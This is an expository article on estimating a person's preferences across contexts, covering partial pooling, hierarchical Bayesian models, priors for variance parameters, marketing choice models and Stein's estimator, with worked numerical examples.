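# Pooling preference evidence across contexts without assuming one shared objective

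## What does it mean to pool evidence about a person's preferences?

Pooling evidence means combining observations from different sources into one estimate. When estimating a person's preferences, the sources are often different parts of that person's life. People choose differently at work, at home, in a shop and when insuring a house, so anyone who infers preferences from choices has to decide how much a choice from one setting should count in another.

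In one public dataset, annotators compared two responses to the same prompt and marked the one they preferred. When the prompt was about cooking lasagne, an annotator listed as "user5" preferred a list of ingredients with numbered instructions. When the prompt asked for last-minute cramming tips, user5 preferred flowing prose to a numbered list. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026), a paper on fitting a language model's answers to individual users, presents these choices as an example of a preferred style that shifts from prompt to prompt. The example is weaker than it looks because the rejected lasagne response contained no recipe, only the remark that there are many great ones, and user5 may have minded that more than the lack of numbered steps.

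Suppose an observer has a record of forty of user5's choices about recipes and two about study advice. User5 chose numbered steps over prose in 36 of the forty recipe choices, but chose prose in both study choices. The observer now has to guess which kind of answer user5 would like for a new question about studying.

### Context, objective and preference evidence

A *context* is the setting of a choice apart from the options: the domain (recipes, study advice), the chooser's role and audience, the stakes, and the wording of the question. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues compare two answers to the question of why the sky is blue. One opens with light from the sun, and the other asks the reader to imagine a flashlight. Which is better depends on whether the asker wants science or an explanation fit for a five-year-old. They borrow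 a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement basic if it is meant to hold under all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. Many, perhaps most, of the comparisons that annotators make for AI developers are non-basic. Pitis and colleagues see this as one reason two annotators can agree as little as 65 percent of the time on which of two responses is better, when random choices would agree 50 percent of the time.

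An *objective* is a function that represents what a person is trying to achieve in a context by giving higher numbers to outcomes the person wants more. Economists call it a utility function and machine-learning researchers call it a reward function. Nobody can observe an objective directly, so observers infer it from *preference evidence*, which means the person's choices, ratings, statements or behaviour. This inference requires a model of how people choose.

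### A model of choice

The standard model describes people who usually, but not always, take the option they want more:

$$P(a \succ b \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\dfrac{u_c(a) - u_c(b)}{s}\right)}$$

Here $P(a \succ b \mid c)$ is the probability that the person takes option $a$ over option $b$ in context $c$. The person's objective in that context is $u_c$, and $u_c(a)$ is the value it gives to option $a$. The positive number $s$ is the amount of *choice noise*, the randomness that the objective does not explain. If the options are equally good, the probability is one half. If $a$ is better by $s$, it is 73 percent, and if $a$ is better by 2.2 times $s$, it is 90 percent. Only the ratio of the gap in value to the noise affects the choices, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot distinguish weak preferences from careless choosing.

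This is the logit model, called the Bradley–Terry model when the comparisons are pairwise. With more than two options, the probability of choosing an option with value $v$ is $\exp(v/s)$ divided by the sum of $\exp(v/s)$ over all the options. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, describes two ways to derive it. The first treats each option's value as the sum of a fixed part and a random part that the chooser draws afresh every time, and a particular distribution for the random part yields the logit formula. The second starts from an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, roughly that the odds between two options stay the same when a third becomes available.

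The axiom behind the logit model can fail. Suppose someone is indifferent between a pony and a bicycle, and picks each half the time. If we add a second bicycle that differs only in colour, the model predicts that they will pick the pony one third of the time, although they have no evident reason to pick it less often than before. The model is an approximation, so some of what it attributes to noise or a change of taste may come from its own assumptions.

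### No pooling, complete pooling, partial pooling

The subscript $c$ in $u_c$ is what the choice of a pooling strategy concerns.

*No pooling* keeps the subscript and estimates each context's objective from that context's evidence alone. This works well enough for recipes, where 36 choices out of 40 give an estimated gap between numbered steps and prose of about 2.2 times $s$. It fails for study advice, where user5 chose prose two times out of two. The best-fitting gap is then infinite, and the observer would have to conclude that user5 will never accept a numbered list of study tips. Yet a person with no preference would pick prose twice in a row a quarter of the time. The estimate has high variance, so another two choices from the same person could produce a completely different one.

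When an analyst compares many groups, high variance also tends to make the groups with the fewest observations look the most extreme. Gelman and Hill's textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models* shows this with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses in 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle County has the highest average, which is based on only two houses. Its radon level may well be high, but probably not as high as that average. Similarly, an analyst who estimates a person's preferences separately in each context should expect the oddest-looking results in the contexts with the least evidence.

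*Complete pooling* drops the subscript and treats all the evidence as coming from one objective that holds in every context. Pooled this way, user5 took numbered steps in 36 of 42 choices (86 percent), so the observer answers the study question with a numbered list. The estimate is steady, but it is biased if the contexts differ. If user5 would really take numbered study tips 30 percent of the time, another four hundred recipe choices would move the pooled figure towards 90 percent, further from the truth. Yu and colleagues make the same point formally, showing that an average over all of a user's topics can keep a bias that more data do not remove. Complete pooling also erases any differences the analyst set out to find. The radon study was meant to locate dangerous counties, and the chapter's objection to complete pooling is "We do not want to pool away the main subject of our study!"

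Which error is worse depends on quantities the observer does not know. With user5's true rate for recipes held at 90 percent, suppose the true rate for study advice is 80 percent. An estimate from two study choices alone then has a root-mean-square error of 28 percentage points, and the pooled estimate has an error of 11. If the true rate for study advice is 30 percent, the errors are 32 and 57 points. The two estimates are equally accurate when that rate is about 53 percent, so with two study choices, pooling is more accurate if the rates for the two contexts differ by less than about 37 points. With twenty study choices, the estimates are equally accurate at about 78 percent, so pooling is more accurate only if the difference is less than about 12 points.

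*Partial pooling* estimates a separate objective for each context but lets evidence from other contexts influence it. Complete pooling forces the estimates to be equal, and no pooling leaves them unconnected. Partial pooling pulls them towards a common value but lets them differ. With only two study choices, the estimate for study advice stays close to what the recipe choices suggest. As study choices accumulate, it moves towards what they show on their own. The observer accepts some bias and aims for a larger reduction in variance. Whether this improves the estimates depends on how much user5's objectives really differ between contexts, which the observer has to estimate or assume.

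### Where the single objective comes in

Researchers often adopt complete pooling without arguing for it, because the standard model in the field has one objective and does not represent context.

In economics that model is a single concave utility function over wealth. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, which makes a person dislike gambles. Since wealth is the only input, the source of a loss makes no difference. A $500 car repair and a $500 roof repair leave the owner equally poor, so at the same odds and prices the owner should buy the same cover against both. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) describes how economists in finance, labour and other fields rely on this when they use estimates of risk aversion from one context to calibrate models of another.

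A large literature in psychology and behavioural economics takes the opposite position, that one person's decisions in different contexts have little or nothing in common, which would be a reason not to pool them. Einav and colleagues find neither extreme compelling. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) test the stability of risk preferences directly in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* and reject it in data on home and car insurance. But the result of such a test depends on the whole model of insurance choice as well as on whether preferences are stable.

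Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, began with the same restriction. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, write that standard methods assume "a single stationary reward", meaning one that stays the same over time. They use records of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with water at one end. At a given junction, a mouse turns one way when it is seeking water and the other way when it is heading home. No fixed reward for places in the maze favours both turns, so a single-reward method has to treat some of them as noise. Sheng and colleagues fitted three rewards, which they interpreted as water-seeking, homing and exploration, and predicted unseen stretches of behaviour better than the single-reward methods they tried.

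Developers train language models using reward models, which are learned functions that score a system's outputs by how much people would like them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the usual practice as fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons of outputs, which implicitly assumes that everyone has the same preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal response to a prompt and another prefers a casual one. The shared model scores the two responses about equally and satisfies neither user.

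The common remedy is a separate reward function for each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a separate function for each type of person in the Bradley–Terry formula. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on a design that gives each user a weight for each of several ways responses can vary, recording how much the user cares about it.

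This allows objectives to differ between people but keeps a single objective for each person, because the same weights apply whether the user is asking about lasagne or exams. Fixed weights can still capture some preferences that change with context, because the features they multiply depend on the prompt as well as the response. A model could represent user5 correctly if it had a feature for "numbered steps in a recipe", but not if it had only a general feature for numbered steps.

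### One person's contexts and many people

An analyst can pool evidence across contexts without pooling it across people, or the reverse. Sheng and colleagues separate a mouse's purposes but fit the same three rewards to all ten mice. In a personalised reward model, each user has their own set of weights, which is fitted to all of that user's purposes together.

Pooling across people and pooling across one person's contexts use almost the same algebra. Marketing researchers routinely pool across people because respondents tire after 15 to 20 answers and few products yield purchase histories longer than 20 observations. Allenby and Rossi's *Hierarchical Bayes Model* does this with the logit formula, a separate set of taste parameters for each respondent, and a distribution that describes how those parameters vary between respondents. Replacing "respondent" with "context" turns this into a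 model of one person. McFadden notes that a single subject who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a crowd of people with fixed but differing utility functions, each of whom chooses once. An observer who sees only one choice per person therefore cannot tell whether tastes vary between people or within each person.

Choices by the same people in several contexts can separate the two. *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences* (2023), a comment on a paper by Barseghyan and Molinari, models a population in which some people apply one utility function in both of two contexts, some apply another in both, and some switch functions between contexts. It shows how to use choices to recover the share of each type and the joint distribution of the switchers' two risk parameters. This distribution determines how much an observer can infer about a switcher's preferences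 in one context from their choices in the other. If a switcher's caution in one context is independent of their caution in the other, no amount of evidence about the first helps predict the second.

Pooling across contexts differs from pooling across people mainly in how the analyst judges similarity. Survey respondents are usually numerous, and the analyst knows little that would distinguish one from another, so it is natural to treat them as draws from one population. Contexts are few, and the analyst knows before seeing any data that recipes are closer to assembly instructions than to letters of condolence. The analyst also decides where one context ends and the next begins. However, all the contexts belong to one person with one memory and one set of habits, which is a reason to expect some carry-over that does not exist between strangers. Complete pooling across people favours the majority,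 while complete pooling across contexts favours whichever part of the person's life left the most records.

Data from other people can still help an observer relate one person's choices across contexts. Einav and colleagues studied almost 13,000 employees of the aluminium producer Alcoa, each of whom made five insurance choices and one decision about retirement savings. They asked whether employees who were more cautious than their colleagues in one decision were also more cautious than their colleagues in the others. This comparison doesn't require anyone to be equally cautious in all six, so everyone could be more careful about, say, dental cover than about savings. Similarly, if most people want prose for study tips, user5's observer can learn that from other people's choices, and then use the forty recipe choices to judge whether user5 favours numbered steps more than most people do.

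## How does partial pooling work?

Partial pooling needs a rule for how far to move each context's estimate towards the common value. The rule usually comes from a *hierarchical model*, which treats each context's parameters as draws from a common distribution that the observer also has to estimate.

In an invented example, an observer uses a person's choices between saving time and saving money to estimate how much that person would pay to save an hour. The estimates are $10 when buying groceries, $14 when commuting, $18 when arranging repairs and $38 when visiting family, with an average of $20. Each has a standard error of $10, meaning that estimates from repeated sets of choices would typically miss the true value by about that much. The observer has to decide how much of the gap between $38 and $20 reflects a real difference in what the person would pay, rather than error in the estimates.

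### The model

The model has three levels. The lowest one describes the data in a context, given the true value there:

$$y_c \mid \theta_c \sim N(\theta_c, \sigma^2)$$

Here $y_c$ is the estimate from context $c$ alone, such as $38, and $\theta_c$ is what the person would really pay. The standard error $\sigma$ depends on the choice noise and on how many choices the observer has. The next level describes how the true values vary:

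$$\theta_c \mid \mu, \tau \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

The common mean is $\mu$, and $\tau^2$ is the *between-context variance*. If $\tau$ is $5, about two thirds of the person's contexts have true values within $5 of $\mu$. This line also assumes *exchangeability*, which means that before seeing the data, the observer knows nothing that distinguishes one context from another. An observer who already knew that this person dotes on their family could not make that assumption.

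The top level is a prior distribution for $\mu$ and $\tau$, which represents what the observer believes about them before seeing the four numbers.

The normal distribution in the first line is an approximation that needs a fair number of choices. It fails for user5's two choices about study advice, which gave an infinite estimate. In such cases the observer can replace the first line with the logit formula and keep the rest of the model. The logic is the same, but the calculation needs a computer.

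### The estimate as a weighted average

Suppose for the moment that the observer knows $\mu$ and $\tau$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $\theta_c$ given the data is proportional to the product of the two normal densities:

$$p(\theta_c \mid y_c) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(y_c-\theta_c)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(\theta_c-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The exponent is quadratic in $\theta_c$, so this is another normal density. Its peak is where the derivative of the exponent is zero, which happens when $(y_c-\theta_c)/\sigma^2 = (\theta_c-\mu)/\tau^2$. Solving for $\theta_c$ gives

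$$\hat\theta_c = w\,y_c + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

and the variance of the density is $w\sigma^2$. The estimate is a weighted average of the context's own data and the common mean. The separate estimates vary around $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, so $w$ is the share of that variation which comes from real differences between contexts. The move towards $\mu$ is called *shrinkage*, and $1-w$ is the shrinkage factor.

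As $\tau$ falls to zero, so does $w$, and every context gets the same estimate, which is complete pooling. As $\tau$ grows without limit, $w$ approaches one and each context keeps its own estimate, which is no pooling. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (Panaro, Röver and Friede, 2026) describes the same two extremes for medical trials, where the contexts are separate studies of one treatment.

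If the standard errors differ, each context has its own weight. With $\tau^2$ at 55, the weight on a context's own data is 0.69 when its standard error is $5 and 0.12 when it is $20, so estimates based on less evidence are pulled more strongly toward the overall mean.

### Estimating the between-context variance

The observer does not know $\tau$ but can estimate it from the spread of the four estimates. Their squared distances from $20 are 100, 36, 4 and 324, which sum to 464. Dividing by three gives a sample variance of about 155. Noise should account for 100 of that, so the *moment estimate* of $\tau^2$ is about 55, which makes $\tau$ about $7.40 and $w$ about 0.35.

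| Context | Own estimate | Partially pooled, standard error $10 | Partially pooled, standard error $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | $10 | $16.5 | $12.3 |
| Commuting | $14 | $17.9 | $15.4 |
| Repairs | $18 | $19.3 | $18.5 |
| Family visits | $38 | $26.4 | $33.8 |

The last column shows the result if the same four estimates were based on nearly three times as many choices. Noise then explains only 36 of the 155, so the estimate of $\tau^2$ rises to 119. The weight rises to 0.77, both because the data are more precise and because more of the spread appears to reflect real differences.

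With unequal standard errors $s_c$ and $k$ contexts, a common choice is the DerSimonian–Laird estimator, which Huang, Röver and Friede (2025), in *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies*, give as

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum_c s_c^{-2} - \sum_c s_c^{-4}\big/\sum_c s_c^{-2}}\right\}$$

where $Q$ is the sum of squared distances from the precision-weighted mean, each divided by $s_c^2$. In the example $Q$ is 4.64 and the denominator is 0.03, which gives 55 again.

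Four contexts provide very little information about $\tau$. If the person valued an hour equally in all four, noise alone would produce a spread at least this wide one time in five, so $\tau$ could be zero. A 95 percent confidence interval for $\tau$ also extends up to about $45. The weight on the context's own data could therefore be anything from zero to 0.95, and the estimate for family visits anything from $20 to $37.

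The moment estimate is also often zero. If the true $\tau$ were $10, as large as the standard error, then about 32 percent of the time the four estimates would still vary less than expected from noise alone. The formula would then return zero and the observer would pool completely. Huang and colleagues note that zero estimates are frequent in medical meta-analyses of two to four studies, even when the studies really differ. They suggest splitting each study into subgroups, such as men and women, to get more units. This makes zeros rarer but adds some upward bias.

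More choices within each context do not solve the problem. Even if the observer had unlimited data and knew that the four true values were exactly $10, $14, $18 and $38, the 95 percent interval for $\tau$ would still run from $7 to $46, because four values are a small sample. The observer would no longer need to pool these four contexts, but would still have little idea what to expect in a fifth.

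### Plugging in an estimate, or averaging over the possibilities

*Empirical Bayes* estimates $\mu$ and $\tau$ from the data and then treats the estimates as if they were the true values, as in the table above. *Full Bayes* gives $\mu$ and $\tau$ a prior distribution and averages over their possible values. With hundreds of contexts the two methods give nearly the same answer, but with four they can differ a good deal.

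Because the shrinkage factor is a curved function of $\tau^2$, plugging in an estimate of $\tau^2$ that is right on average still gives shrinkage that is too strong on average. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) avoids this by estimating the shrinkage factor directly. When the common mean also has to be estimated from the data, the unbiased estimate of the factor is $(k-3)\sigma^2$ divided by the sum of squares, a formula that also appears in Stein's theorem about estimating several quantities at once. In the example, this gives 100/464, or 0.22, instead of 0.65, and the estimate for family visits rises from $26.4 to $34.1.

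That is a large change for a technical correction, and it's hard to be confident in either number. *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* (Morris, 1983) requires at least three more contexts than there are parameters describing the common mean, so four contexts are the minimum. Under its formula, if $\tau$ is $7.40 and the observer knows it, partial pooling reduces the expected squared error by 48 percent compared with no pooling. If the observer instead uses the unbiased shrinkage factor from four contexts, the reduction is 16 percent, so most of the possible benefit depends on knowing how much the person varies.

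Plugging in also understates the remaining uncertainty. With $\mu$ fixed at $20 and $\tau^2$ at 55, the estimate for family visits has a standard deviation of $5.90. A full Bayesian calculation with a moderate prior gives almost the same estimate, about $26, but a standard deviation of $8.60, because it allows for error in both plugged-in numbers. Morris's correction within empirical Bayes adds a term that grows with a context's distance from the mean, where a mistake about the shrinkage factor matters most. This raises the standard error for family visits to $10.70, slightly more than the $10 that the observer had without pooling.

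*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) traces this objection to the statistician Dennis Lindley, whom Morris quotes as saying that "there is no one less Bayesian than an empirical Bayesian". The objection is that the prior depends on the same data it is then combined with. In 1981, Lindley and John Deely worked out his remedy, which was to put a proper prior on $\mu$ and $\tau$ and use that prior to let data from the other groups inform each estimate.

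How badly plug-in intervals perform depends on the setting. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) cites a case where noise is large relative to the real differences, and standard 95 percent intervals contain the true value only 74 percent of the time. These percentages are averages over groups. For a single group far from the others, coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero, according to *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (2022). Family visits could be such a group. This risk comes from assuming that one normal distribution describes all the contexts, so averaging over $\tau$ does not remove it, but using a distribution with heavier tails can reduce it.

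Standard shrinkage, whether empirical or fully Bayesian, usually also assumes that the amount of evidence in a context is unrelated to the true value there. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) calls this assumption *prior independence* and examines what happens when it fails. It could easily fail for preferences. Someone who would pay a lot for an extra hour with their family takes the fast train at every price on offer, so the observer never learns the most they would pay. The estimate for this high-value context then has the largest standard error, so the model shrinks that estimate the most.

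### Choosing a prior for τ

Full Bayes requires a prior for $\tau$, and with few contexts the choice matters. If the observer has no prior information about $\mu$ and the standard errors are equal, the probability of $\tau$ after seeing the data is

$$p(\tau \mid y) \propto p(\tau)\,(\sigma^2+\tau^2)^{-(k-1)/2}\exp\left(-\frac{S}{2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}\right)$$

where $S$ is the sum of squares, 464 in the example. Everything after $p(\tau)$ is the likelihood, which measures how well a value of $\tau$ fits the data. It is remarkably flat. The best-fitting value is $7.40, but zero fits 85 percent as well, and $20 fits about half as well. The prior therefore settles much of the question.

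A uniform prior treats all values of $\tau$ alike, so it favors values above $7.40, where the range is much larger than below. In the example, it leaves a 5 percent probability that $\tau$ exceeds $58, which is implausibly high when all four estimates lie between $10 and $38. With two contexts, a uniform prior gives no valid posterior, because the likelihood falls only as fast as $1/\tau$ and the total probability is infinite. Gelman (2006) observes in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* that this amounts to no shrinkage, whatever the data.

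Gelman illustrates the problem with data on coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test, in eight schools. A uniform prior works well with all eight, but with only the first three it leaves so much probability on implausibly large differences between schools that the estimates shrink too little. He replaces it with a half-Cauchy distribution, which is highest at zero and declines slowly, and sets its scale at 25 points, somewhat above the variation he expects. He recommends this kind of prior when there are fewer than about five groups. A later post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours the half-normal, whose tail falls much faster.

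Applying several of these methods to the family-visits estimate gives the following:

| Treatment of τ | Weight on own data | Value of an hour, family visits |
|---|---|---|
| Moment estimate, plugged in | 0.35 | $26.4 |
| Unbiased shrinkage factor, plugged in | 0.78 | $34.1 |
| Full Bayes, uniform prior | 0.56 | $30.1 |
| Full Bayes, half-Cauchy prior, scale $10 | 0.34 | $26.1 |
| Full Bayes, half-normal prior, scale $10 | 0.32 | $25.7 |

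The last two rows agree because both priors make a $\tau$ of $40 or $50 unlikely, which seems reasonable for a person whose average is $20. But this is an assumption about people, and we can't test it with the four numbers.

Gelman argues against using an inverse-gamma prior for $\tau^2$ with both parameters close to zero, which was once popular because it was mathematically convenient and looked uninformative. This prior concentrates probability near $\tau=0$, a value the data can never rule out, so the results depend on exactly how small the parameters are. The course notes *Hierarchical Gaussian Models* analyse the eight schools with a prior from this family. The school with the largest measured effect, 28 points, ends up with an estimate of 8.7, and some of that reduction probably comes from the prior.

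It would be better to learn what values of $\tau$ are typical. Panaro and colleagues collected 3,062 medical meta-analyses. Most had too few studies to determine their own $\tau$, but together they provided enough data to estimate how large $\tau$ usually is. The researchers assumed that the values came from a half-normal distribution, estimated its scale, and recommended the result as a prior for new meta-analyses.

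For log odds ratios, the prior's scale was 0.4 for differences between studies in a treatment's effect, and 0.07 for differences between studies in how that effect varied between two groups of patients. A customary default of 0.5 would be far too wide for the second quantity. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) similarly uses many pairs of genetic variants and regulatory proteins to supply a prior for a pair with few studies.

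An observer of preferences can do the same with data from other people. One person provides only a few contexts, but a thousand people with four contexts each provide plenty of evidence about how much a person's preferences usually vary between contexts. This helps only if the preferences of the person in question vary about as much as the others' do.

### Many people in many contexts

With many people the observer can also separate two things that the four-context example runs together. Perhaps this person is unusually generous with money on family visits, or perhaps everybody is. The standard model breaks person $p$'s estimate in context $c$ into parts:

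$$y_{pc} = \mu + a_p + b_c + g_{pc} + \varepsilon_{pc}$$

The overall mean is $\mu$. The person effect $a_p$ is how much more this person pays for an hour than others do, across all contexts. The context effect $b_c$ is how much more people in general pay in this context. The person-by-context effect, or interaction, $g_{pc}$ is the remaining difference specific to this person in this context, and $\varepsilon_{pc}$ is noise. To separate the interaction from the noise, the observer needs either several choices per person in each context or a reliable standard error.

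The context effect changes the value that an estimate shrinks towards. If people generally pay $15 more on family visits than they do on average, the model predicts $35 for someone whose average is $20. Partial pooling would hardly move an estimate of $38 for that person's family visits, because it is already close to $35. Without the context effect, the model would shrink the estimate towards $20 and treat the general increase on family visits as noise.

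Carry-over depends on the other two effects. Let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance of the person effects and $\sigma_g^2$ the variance of the interactions, with all the effects independent. In each context, a person's true value differs from the context's average by $a_p+g_{pc}$. Two contexts share only $a_p$, so the correlation between a person's positions in them is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_g^2}$$

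This formula does not include the context effects, so people's relative positions can carry over even when the averages differ, as in the comparison of Alcoa employees. The average could also be the same in both contexts while $\rho$ is zero.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.3, and someone is known to be 2 standard deviations above average in one context. The best prediction for another context is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ standard deviations above average. Knowing the first position removes $\rho^2$, or 9 percent, of the variance in the second. The person has about a 74 percent chance of being above average in the new context, compared with 50 percent for a stranger. This improves a guess about what they want but leaves it far from certain.

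Evidence from several contexts helps more, because their interactions partly cancel out, which makes the person effect easier to estimate. With $m$ contexts measured without noise, the share of variance explained in a new one is $m\rho^2/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. For $\rho = 0.3$ and five contexts, that is 20 percent. The share can never exceed $\rho$, so at least 70 percent of the variance would remain unexplained even after observing this person in every other part of their life.

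### Hierarchical models in marketing

Marketing researchers use these models because they get only about 15 to 20 answers from each respondent. Rossi and Allenby's *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* points out that choice models may need as many as 1,000 observations per parameter before the usual large-sample approximations work.

In a study that Allenby and Rossi use as an illustration, a regional bank wanted to sell credit cards outside its home area. It telephoned 946 customers and showed each one 13 to 17 pairs of cards, asking which card they preferred in each pair. The two cards differed in two features, such as interest rate and annual fee. The model had 14 taste parameters per person, about as many as the answers each person gave. Nobody judged all the features, so estimating each person's tastes separately was impossible.

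In their logit model, the researchers assumed that tastes follow a multivariate normal distribution across people, with a mean that depends on age, income and gender. They estimated everything together with *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that replaces an intractable calculation with repeated random draws:

1. For each person, draw a plausible set of tastes, given that person's choices and the current description of the population.
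2. Draw a plausible population mean, given everyone's current tastes.
3. Draw plausible variances and correlations of tastes, again given everyone's current tastes.
4. Return to the first step.

The researchers ran 20,000 rounds, and the draws settled into a stable pattern after about 6,000. Partial pooling happens in the first step. Someone with few informative answers gets draws close to what is typical for people like them, while someone whose answers clearly show different preferences gets draws that follow those answers. The variation between rounds reflects uncertainty about both the population and the person, so the method is fully Bayesian.

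On average, customers marked down a card from an out-of-state bank by 3.8 units on the model's value scale and valued a low annual fee at 4.2 units. The two tastes had a correlation of 0.55, meaning that people who cared more about a low fee tended to mind an out-of-state bank less. The model therefore predicts a penalty of only 1.6 units for a customer whose taste for low fees is one standard deviation above average, even if that customer never answered a question about out-of-state banks. An observer of preferences wants to make the same kind of inference, but between two contexts instead of two features.

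The correlation also affected which incentive the bank should offer. Low fixed interest made an out-of-state card more attractive on average than a low fee did, but a low fee gave more people a very strong preference for the card (7.5 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for low interest). A bank looking for customers willing to switch cares about those people, so it would have chosen the wrong incentive if it had analyzed only the average customer.

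The 14,799 choices made the population's tastes fairly clear, but only about 16 came from any one customer, so the model was much less informative about individuals. For one randomly chosen respondent, Allenby and Rossi show that several tastes could plausibly be positive or negative. They warn that using single best estimates for individuals leads to overconfident predictions.

Other marketing researchers have applied hierarchical models to the same people in different contexts. *Similarities in Choice Behavior Across Product Categories* uses households' purchases in five categories to test whether a household that is sensitive to price in one is also sensitive in the others. Estimating each household's price sensitivity separately in each category and then correlating the estimates would bias the correlation towards zero, because each estimate contains independent noise. If noise makes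 up half the variance of the estimates, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3.

The study avoids this by fitting one hierarchical model to all five categories and estimating how true sensitivities correlate across them. The correlations range from 0.32 for price to 0.58 for a product's appearance in store advertisements, much larger than earlier methods had found. Inconsistency that appears when each context is estimated separately may therefore be noise.

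The person-by-context model cannot represent a negative correlation between contexts, because the variance of the shared person effect, $\sigma_a^2$, cannot be negative. *Consumers' Price Sensitivities Across Complementary Categories* finds such correlations in all three pairs of products it studies, each made up of products that people use together. Shoppers who were more sensitive to the price of one product in a pair tended to be less sensitive to the price of the other. For such cases, the observer needs either a separate correlation for each pair of contexts, which means 15 correlations for six contexts and 190 for twenty, or a way to derive the correlations from how similar the contexts are.

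## Must contexts be alike for pooling to help?

The hierarchical model assumes that a person's true values in different contexts come from a common distribution. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved that pooling can reduce error without this assumption, even when the quantities being estimated are unrelated. His result seems to let an observer pool all of a person's contexts without checking whether they are alike.

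### Stein's theorem

Suppose an observer has $k$ independent estimates $y_c$. Each follows a normal distribution around its true value $\theta_c$, with the same known variance $\sigma^2$. If the observer uses each estimate as it stands, the expected total squared error is $k\sigma^2$. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that when $k$ is three or more, another estimator has a lower expected total whatever the true values are. With one or two quantities, no estimator can improve on the separate estimates in this way. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula that achieves the improvement:

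$$\hat\theta_c = t_c + \left(1 - \frac{(k-2)\sigma^2}{\sum_j (y_j - t_j)^2}\right)(y_c - t_c)$$

The target $t_c$ can be any number that the observer fixes before seeing the data. If the estimates fall very close to their targets, the bracket is negative, and replacing it with zero reduces the expected error further.

The table applies the formula to the four estimates of what a person would pay to save an hour, each with a standard error of $10.

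| Target | Groceries | Commuting | Repairs | Family visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate estimates) | $10 | $14 | $18 | $38 |
| $25, the person's hourly wage | $15.3 | $17.9 | $20.5 | $33.4 |
| $0 | $9.0 | $12.6 | $16.3 | $34.3 |
| $1,000 | $10.05 | $14.05 | $18.05 | $38.05 |

The theorem holds whether we shrink the estimates toward the wage, which is a sensible target, or toward $1,000, which is an absurd one. The target determines whether the estimate for groceries goes up or down, but shrinkage lowers the expected total error either way.

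How much lower depends on the target. James and Stein derive the exact expected total:

$$\sigma^2\left[k - (k-2)^2\, E\left(\frac{1}{k-2+2K}\right)\right]$$

where $K$ is a Poisson random variable with mean $\sum_c(\theta_c-t_c)^2/2\sigma^2$. If the targets are exactly right, this equals $2\sigma^2$ however many contexts there are, a reduction of 50 percent for four contexts and 96 percent for fifty. With four contexts, the reduction is 22 percent if every true value is one standard error from its target, 6 percent at two standard errors and 1 percent at five. With a target of $1,000 it is less than a hundredth of a percent. The gain is always positive, but an observer who knows nothing about where the true values lie should expect it to be negligible.

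### Why the separate estimates can be improved

Noise tends to push a set of estimates away from any fixed target. Suppose each of the four true values is $10 from its target, so the squared distances sum to 400. Noise adds 100 per context on average, which raises the expected sum for the estimates to 800. Halving each estimate's distance from its target would halve the expected total error.

The observer doesn't know the true distances, but can use the observed sum of squares to judge how much to shrink the estimates. Because this judgment is imperfect, the reduction in error in this case is 22 percent rather than 50. Always halving the distance would greatly increase the error if the true values were far from the targets. The James–Stein formula shrinks the estimates less the further they are from the targets. With three or more estimates, the sum of squares is informative enough that the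 formula never does worse on average than leaving them unshrunk.

In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson give another explanation, which they credit to the statistician Stephen Stigler. It uses a graph with one point per context, with the estimate on the horizontal axis and the true value on the vertical. Using the separate estimates amounts to drawing a line with a slope of one. That line is right for predicting estimates from true values, because the errors around each true value average out. But the observer needs to predict true values from estimates, and the best line for that is flatter, because the highest estimates tend to have upward errors. With many contexts, its slope is the weight $w$ from the hierarchical model.

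With only two points, both lines pass through them and coincide, which roughly explains why two quantities are not enough. When the true values are far apart compared with the noise, the lines nearly coincide and pooling helps little. Neither explanation requires the contexts to have anything in common.

### The total and the single context

The guarantee applies to the total expected squared error across contexts. Suppose the observer sets a target of $20 in every context. This is right for groceries, commuting and repairs, but the person would pay $45 for family visits. The James–Stein formula reduces the total expected squared error by 15 percent. The expected squared error falls by 36 percent in each of the first three contexts but rises by 47 percent for family visits.

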